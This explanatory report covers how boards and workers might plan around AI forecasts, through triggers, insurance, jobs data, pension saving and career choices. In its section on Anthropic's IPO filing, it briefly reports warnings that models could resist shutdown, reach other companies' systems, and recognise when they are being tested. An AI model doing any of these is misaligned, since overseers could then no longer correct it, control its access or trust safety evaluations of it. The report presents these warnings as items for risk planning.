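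### Signposts and triggers

Planners who prepare for several futures need a way to tell which one is arriving. RAND researchers working on plans for the US Army used the term "signpost" for an event that shows one of a plan's assumptions may be failing. A trigger is the level at which the planners have agreed to act. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), guidance on UK directors' duties, similarly recommends escalation in response to events as well as periodic monitoring. The invoice company might use the following signposts and triggers.

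| Signpost | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly trial of an AI agent on 50 of last month's jobs | It completes 80% or more without correction, two quarters running | Sign no contract longer than two years; review hiring |
| Main AI supplier's service | It stops for more than a day, or the supplier announces a pause | Move urgent work to the fallback; call a board meeting |
| Insurance renewal | The insurer excludes losses caused by AI agents | Stop agents making payments until the company has other cover or a reserve |
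| Law in the main markets | Legislators pass a rule on automated payments | Put the cost of compliance in the next budget |
| Rivals' prices | The company loses three large bids to rivals at least 25% cheaper | Reconsider what the company sells |
| Speed of AI research | METR estimates a fivefold speed-up at a leading AI company | Redo the strategy on the assumption that AI can do most office work within three years |

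The trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. If the company needs nine months to retrain staff, AI will keep improving during that time. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, agents that can complete one-hour tasks at the trigger will be able to complete tasks of almost five hours by the time the retraining ends. If it doubles every seven months, they will be able to complete tasks of about two and a half hours. Directors should therefore set a lower trigger if they think AI is improving faster.

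A low trigger causes more false alarms, and so does a small trial. An agent whose true success rate is 70% would complete at least 40 of 50 jobs about 8% of the time by luck. Requiring two good quarters in a row cuts that chance to about 0.6%, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 80% would then pass only about a third of the time. The company could run more jobs in each trial, which costs more but makes both false alarms and missed signals less common.

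### Whether the methods improve decisions

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell. Planners at the oil company described a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973, and its managers reacted faster than their rivals. But people retell the story because the exercise succeeded, so one can't judge from it how often scenario planning helps.

Two studies suggest that working with scenarios can improve people's judgment, but neither shows that companies go on to make more money. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that a full scenario exercise made management students less influenced by how a problem was worded.

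Philip Tetlock found that imagining scenarios can lead people to overestimate how likely those scenarios are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to imagine several possible futures for a country and then judge how likely each was. Only one of the futures could happen, but the experts' probabilities added up to well over 100%, because each future seemed more likely once they had pictured it in detail. The more open-minded experts, who had otherwise forecast best, were the most susceptible. A board that spends an afternoon on a vivid scenario of AI taking over its industry may likewise overestimate the chance of it. Directors can reduce this danger by writing down their probabilities before the exercise and using the scenarios only to test plans.

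Robust decision making has had its most important uses in water planning. The US Bureau of Reclamation, for example, used it in a 2012 study of the Colorado River to find which combinations of drought and demand would cause shortages. Planners can use such studies to find weaknesses they had not noticed. It is very hard to show that the final decisions were better, because nobody can see how the same river would have fared over the same 50 years under a plan made another way. Companies will have the same problem with their plans for AI.

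A more obvious weakness of triggers is that managers may ignore them. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which 80% of executives reported that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI policy or framework in response. Market Business News points out that some of the others may have fixed the fault in another way. But a board can easily treat each incident as a one-off if it has not agreed beforehand what would make it act.

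### What boards did in 2025 and 2026

Most boards had begun to supervise AI by 2026, but many lacked the information these methods require. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. According to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, 71% thought their board needed to know more about AI. Some 82% either received no figures linking AI's results and risks to business performance or rated those figures as fair or poor, and 75% said the same of figures on the return on AI investments. A director without good figures would struggle to judge whether a system really saves $4 million a year, let alone whether AI will replace it.

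Boards were better prepared on cybersecurity, perhaps because they have had longer to get used to it. In the same survey, 93% of directors were worried about the effect of a cyber incident over the next three years. In the previous 12 months, 58% had met more often with the company's head of information security, and 44% had clarified who must be told about a serious incident.

The IBM survey covered 3,221 senior executives at large organisations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in September 2026. Of these, 98% said their organisation had made someone at board level responsible for AI risk, but only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. More than half admitted gaps in how they covered suppliers' AI, and 21% monitored that risk continuously. When their rules had not kept up with AI, 56% carried on within agreed limits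 and about a third waited. IBM sells AI and advice on managing it, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

Boards also vary in how often they discuss AI. A board with good signposts would not need to discuss it at every meeting, as long as someone watched the signposts between meetings. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* therefore does not necessarily show neglect.

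### What insurers will cover

Companies often insure against risks they can't remove, but insurers have become wary of AI. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI and selling separate policies for it. Cyber insurance developed the same way. Older policies covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers excluded those losses and began selling separate cover. During such a change, a company can lose protection at a routine renewal without noticing, so its managers should check its directors' liability, professional errors, cyber and general liability policies. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, finds that many boards are poorly prepared on insurance.

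Insurers can cover ordinary accidents because they rarely happen to everyone at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a faulty AI agent. If the faults are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for all of them together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. An insurer that had set its premiums for independent faults could go bankrupt in that year.

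AI developers already have trouble getting enough insurance. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than the damages it might have to pay in lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. A customer whose contract entitles it to compensation from an AI supplier should therefore ask whether the supplier could pay if many customers claimed at once.

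### How Anthropic warned its investors

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must publish a document that sets out the main risks to investors. In September 2026, shortly after the resignation posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word the risk of ending civilisation. Anthropic's document became public that autumn. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the document from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

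Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with great autonomy. The passages quoted in press reports include no probability or date, although Hubinger's post had given both. They mostly present safety failures as a danger to Anthropic's business, through lawsuits, regulation or reputational damage, which is the normal purpose of such a document. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

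The more specific warnings are more useful to companies that buy Anthropic's models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that models could resist being shut down or gain access to other companies' systems, and that even all insurers together might not cover a catastrophic incident. The *Hindustan Times* quotes an admission that models may recognise when Anthropic is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Anthropic also warned that a shortage of computing power could prevent it from serving customers adequately. A manager could add each of these to a risk register and plan for it.

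Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 on 18 November, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they closed 17.1% higher on their first day of trading. This is weak evidence about what investors think of the catastrophic risks, because an investor who fears extinction cannot protect herself by buying something else. As Zvi remarks, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, and the same is true of every other company's shares.

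## What the forecasts mean for workers' decisions

Workers face the same forecasts as company boards but have fewer ways to spread the risk. A company can rent a system instead of buying it, or keep a second supplier, while a worker has one career, trains for it once or twice, and saves for one retirement.

### From a one-year course to a 40-year pension

A forecast matters more to some decisions than to others, partly because some decisions commit people for longer. The table compares four commitments that begin in January 2027. The chances of AGI combine the LEAP experts' median answers. The last column assumes a constant risk of 1.05% a year, which compounds to Hubinger's 10% over a decade.

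| Commitment | Ends | AGI by then | No AI catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year course | 2027 | Under 20% | 99% |
| Four-year degree | 2030 | Under 20% | 96% |
| 25-year mortgage | 2051 | About 40% | 77% |
| 40 years of pension saving | 2066 | About 60% | 66% |

People who expect AGI soon would put much higher numbers in the AGI column. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A worker who took the one-year course would only just have finished it by then.

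A short commitment can be harder to leave early than a long one. A homeowner can sell after five years, and a saver can stop paying into a pension, but a student who leaves a four-year degree after three years may have no qualification. Graduates also need decades of work to recover the cost of a degree, so a forecast for 2040 matters to someone who will graduate in 2030.

The two kinds of risk in the table call for different responses. A worker can retrain or keep some cash in case AI changes her job, but nothing she does with her own career or savings will protect her from extinction. Extinction risk does give her some reason to prefer benefits that come sooner, and she can calculate how strong that reason is.

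### What has happened to young workers

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from the US payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

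Total employment among young workers fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the more exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

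Remote work could explain some or all of this pattern. The jobs that AI can help with are mostly done at a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home, and managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that exposure to AI and to remote work, tested separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero.

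The Harvard economist David Deming also favours remote work as the explanation for the fall in junior hiring. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a*, 2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. But he thinks remote work and AI may be connected causes. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to automate.

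Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, reduced the gap only to 15.2 points. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduced it more, to 9.1 points. With controls for education, remote work and interest rates together, the gap was 8.0 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. The smaller gap after controlling for education could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI has hurt them because it is good at what they learned at college.

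Unemployment figures give less support to the idea that AI is keeping graduates from finding jobs. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US college graduates. They also cite German research that attributes most of the decline in young people's employment to the recession. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) notes that unemployment has also risen among young Americans without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

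These findings can all be true, because employment in an occupation exposed to AI can fall without a rise in unemployment. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, though she is still worse off, perhaps for years.

The payroll data covers a period when AI mostly helped people with short tasks. Transformative AI would be a different technology, so the data doesn't measure what AI will do in the next decade. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, says in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that the effects so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five, 10 or 15 years. That is a reason not to take comfort from weak effects, and also not to project the 19% gap into the future. The data can still provide an early sign of change if the gap begins to spread to older workers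 or if employers start dismissing people instead of just hiring fewer.

### What forecasters expect for jobs

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the LEAP experts' median forecast was that white-collar employment would grow 2% by 2030, while some AI industry leaders predicted unemployment of at least 10% to 20%.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute survey led by Ezra Karger, covered employment as well as economic growth. It polled 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, their median forecast had the share of US adults working or looking for work falling from 62.6% in 2025 to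 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

A fall of that size would be painful, but most adults who work today would still have jobs. Someone who thinks AI will be able to do nearly everything might find the forecast implausibly mild. The economists were very uncertain, with an 80% range for 2050 of 45.5% to 61%. They answered before METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, so they might now give the rapid scenario more than 14%.

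Other forecasts count people who have to change jobs, a larger group than those who end up out of work. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) put "globally" in its headline, although the article itself states that the forecast covers the US. Spread evenly, the displacement would affect about 1.5 million people a year. Employers attributed only 120,136 planned job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2026, roughly a tenth of that pace, and some may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

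Forecasters on Metaculus expect a modest fall in total employment but large differences between occupations. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports forecasts for 2035 of a 17.2% decline in the most exposed jobs and 4.6% growth in the least exposed. A 17.2% decline over ten years is about 1.9% a year. If careers last 45 years, about 2.2% of an occupation's workers retire every year, so employers could shrink the occupation at that rate without dismissing anyone, by replacing only about one retiree in seven. Newcomers would have better prospects than this suggests, because vacancies also open up when people change occupation. Even so, a decline that poses little threat to a 50-year-old already in the occupation could leave far fewer openings for someone about to start training.

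### Saving for a pension when the risk is 1% a year

People who take a 10% risk of extinction seriously sometimes wonder whether to keep paying into a pension. Savers value money less the later it arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 40 years away is worth 31% (1/1.03⁴⁰) of the same benefit today.

Extinction risk is a second reason to value a future benefit less, because the saver may not live to enjoy it. If the yearly risk is *r* and the discount rate is *d*, each year of delay multiplies the benefit's value by (1 − *r*)/(1 + *d*). With *r* at 1.05% and *d* at 3%, this is about 0.961, the same as discounting at 4.1% with no extinction risk. A constant yearly risk therefore has about the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount.

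At 1.05% a year, the chance that no catastrophe happens in 40 years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the danger lasts for only one decade, because people either solve the problem or stop building the systems that cause it, the chance is 90%. (Both figures leave out the ordinary risk of dying before retirement, which savers already live with.)

A simple model shows how much less a person should save given AI risk. Suppose that every doubling of her spending improves her life by the same amount, and that without AI risk she would save 10% of a sum of money for retirement and spend the rest now. She therefore gives retirement one-ninth of the weight she gives the present. With AI risk, she multiplies that weight by *p*, her chance of reaching retirement, so the share she should save is *p*/(9 + *p*).

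| Belief about AI catastrophe | Chance of reaching retirement | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 100% | 10% |
| 10% over the next decade, then none | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1.05% every year for 40 years | 66% | 6.8% |
| 70% over the next three years, then none | 30% | 3.2% |

The last row uses Marcus Williams's figure without his condition that there is no regulation or slowdown. Even someone who believed that figure should still save about a third as much as before, provided she expected the survivors to be safe afterwards. Pension saving becomes pointless only if the risk is very high and lasts for decades. A risk of about 1.9% a year for all 40 years, or 17% a decade, would halve her saving.

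An employer's contribution strengthens the case for saving. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar a worker pays in, the two dollars are worth about $1.30 on average after allowing for a 34% chance that she never spends them, before any investment growth. Borrowing heavily because the world might end is a bad plan, since repayments start the next month.

### When money matters less, or more

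In the model, money stays about as useful to survivors as it is now, but AI could make it more or less useful. If AI made food, housing and medicine almost free, or if governments gave everyone a generous income, private savings would matter less. If AI instead drove down wages while profits rose, people without savings would have little to live on.

Some expert forecasts support the second possibility. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute survey was that, in the rapid scenario, the richest 10% of Americans would hold 75% of national wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, expects AI to "disproportionately benefit owners of capital at the expense of workers".

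Suppose a saver thinks there is a 34% chance that her savings will be worthless to her, because of either extinction or abundance, a 20% chance that wages will collapse, and a 46% chance of an ordinary retirement. Saving is as worthwhile as it would be without AI if a dollar is worth 2.7 times as much to her after a wage collapse as in an ordinary retirement, since 0.46 + 0.20 × 2.7 = 1. In the model, this holds if the collapse would otherwise leave her with about 37% of what she would spend in an ordinary retirement. That is plausible for someone who depends entirely on her wages, so AI may be no reason for her to save less.

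How a worker holds her savings may matter more than how much she saves. She could lose her job at 35, but she usually can't draw on a pension until she is about 60. Goldman Sachs found that workers displaced by past automation lost more in earnings than other people who lost their jobs. This is a reason to build up a few months' spending in cash before putting more into a pension than an employer will match. Shares would give her a small part of the profits from AI, but they could fall for years if investors have overpaid for them.

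### Career advice, and the case for ignoring forecasts

Career advice based on AI exposure depends heavily on how exposure is measured. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six recent projections and found that they differed markedly. They then estimated exposure across 923 jobs and 19,000 tasks from what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do, and combined their results with other projections so that the ranking wouldn't depend on one set of assumptions. This is sensible, but it can't remove errors that the projections share. A model based on queries from 2025 also reflects how people used AI that year, not how they will use it over the careers of today's 20-year-olds, which could last until about 2070.

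Projections published since 2020 agree that better-paid and more complex jobs are more exposed. Exposure doesn't necessarily mean replacement, so these projections alone don't give a student reason to avoid complex work. Rost and Stephany ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined needing extra capacity for either standard, clearly structured tasks or tasks that called for judgement and knowledge of the context. Those who imagined the complex tasks were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. So AI may be able to help with much of a complex job while employers still want a person to do it. However, these were managers' stated intentions in mid-2026, and they might change their minds as AI improves.

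Employers' forecasts favour work that needs physical presence. UA.News' *WEF expects AI to create 19 million and eliminate 18 million jobs* summarises the World Economic Forum's latest jobs report, in which more than 1,500 employers expected the largest gains by 2032 in farming, construction and nursing, and 22% fewer web developers. Vesti.bg's *До 2032 г. се очаква ръст от 89 млн. работни места* adds that employers ranked the ability to work with AI first among the skills they will want, but that seven of the top ten skills were not technical. These five-year forecasts assume fairly steady progress, so they are a reasonable guide to choosing a one-year course but a poor one to planning a whole career.

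Some economists give people good reason to ignore such forecasts. Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that the research on AI and young workers is "collectively inconclusive", and that the list of jobs at risk will change as the technology does. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a television programme about microchips that warned of widespread unemployment in offices, shops and factories. Someone who refused to train for office work because of that programme would probably have regretted the decision.

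This advice is weak because nobody can choose a career without some forecast. A student who ignores AI and enrols on a four-year accountancy degree is assuming that accountants' pay will stay high long enough to cover the cost of the degree. She would do better to work out how many years that would take.

### A long training or a short one

A hypothetical 20-year-old can start either a degree or a short course in January 2027. The degree takes four years, and graduates in the field earn $60,000 a year. The short course takes one year and leads to a job that pays $40,000 a year in a trade less exposed to AI. Both cost $10,000 a year in fees. These amounts are invented. She discounts future money at 3% a year.

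By the end of 2030, the short course would have put her $137,000 ahead in today's value, because she would have earned a wage for three years instead of paying fees. After that, the degree would earn her an extra $20,000 a year for as long as employers pay graduates more. That extra pay lasts until the end of 2032 on an early timeline, in which AI can do most office work by the end of 2028, and until the end of 2050 on a late one.

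| | Early timeline | Late timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay and extra fees up to 2030 | −$137,000 | −$137,000 |
| Extra pay afterwards | +$34,000 | +$264,000 |
| Degree compared with short course | −$103,000 | +$127,000 |

The degree is the better choice on average if she puts the chance of the early timeline below 127/(127 + 103), or 55%. For the degree to come out ahead, graduates' higher pay has to last until about the end of 2039. The LEAP experts' answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by then, and employers would need time to adopt it, so the degree is the better choice for someone who agrees with them. Someone who agrees with Lifland and colleagues could reasonably choose the short course.

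She can include the risk of extinction by raising her discount rate from 3% to 4.05%, which lowers the break-even chance from 55% to 49%. This change would alter her decision only if she was already close to undecided, so the risk of extinction matters much less to this choice than when employers will stop paying more for a degree.

She could also take the short course first and decide about the degree a year later. Starting the degree a year late would cost her about $60,000 if the late timeline turned out to be right, but she would avoid the $103,000 loss if the early one did. If a year were enough to show which timeline was right, waiting would be better than starting the degree at once if she thought the early timeline had more than a 37% chance. One year will not settle it, but she could choose signposts as a company does, such as the share of last year's graduates who found work in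 the field within six months.

The short course looks worse if displaced office workers move into the same trade and push down its pay, or if robots improve quickly. The degree looks better if she would enjoy the work more, and worse if its graduates can't find a first job. The payroll data suggests this may already be happening in fields exposed to AI. A degree that awards a usable qualification after two years would reduce her loss if transformative AI arrives early.

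### What individuals cannot decide

A 20-year-old can choose her training, but she cannot make firms hire beginners. Junior staff traditionally become experts by doing the simple tasks that managers are most willing to give to AI. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will then develop the experienced workers they still want. Each firm has an incentive to let competitors train beginners and to recruit them once they have experience, but if every firm does this, there will be too few experienced workers. Industry-wide training levies or shared apprenticeships could prevent that, but employers or governments would have to set them up.

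Employers also decide whether current staff learn to use AI. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that companies are not formally training people, so employees use AI like a better search engine and get little from it. Employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expected 64% of workers to need new training by 2032, and 14% to need it but not get it. Those shares were 59% and 11% in the 2025 edition, according to Vesti.bg.

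Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey supported retraining more than any other public policy. About 72% favoured a programme for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. They estimated that in the rapid scenario it would add one percentage point to the share of adults in the labour force by 2030, or about 2.8 million people. That gain is modest compared with the fall they expected, and they gave the programme only a 10% chance of becoming law. Only 14% of economists supported a guaranteed job for everyone, compared with 57% of the public.

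Governments also have to decide when to act. Goldman Sachs warns that companies may automate faster in a recession, when displaced workers would find it hardest to get new jobs, so unemployment insurance needs to be ready before one begins. In July 2026, more than 200 economists called for urgent action on similar grounds, warning that "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (Human Resources Director, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026).

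Individual workers have even less control over the risk of extinction. They can vote, campaign or take jobs in AI safety, but only AI companies and governments can decide how quickly to build more powerful systems and what tests those systems must pass first.
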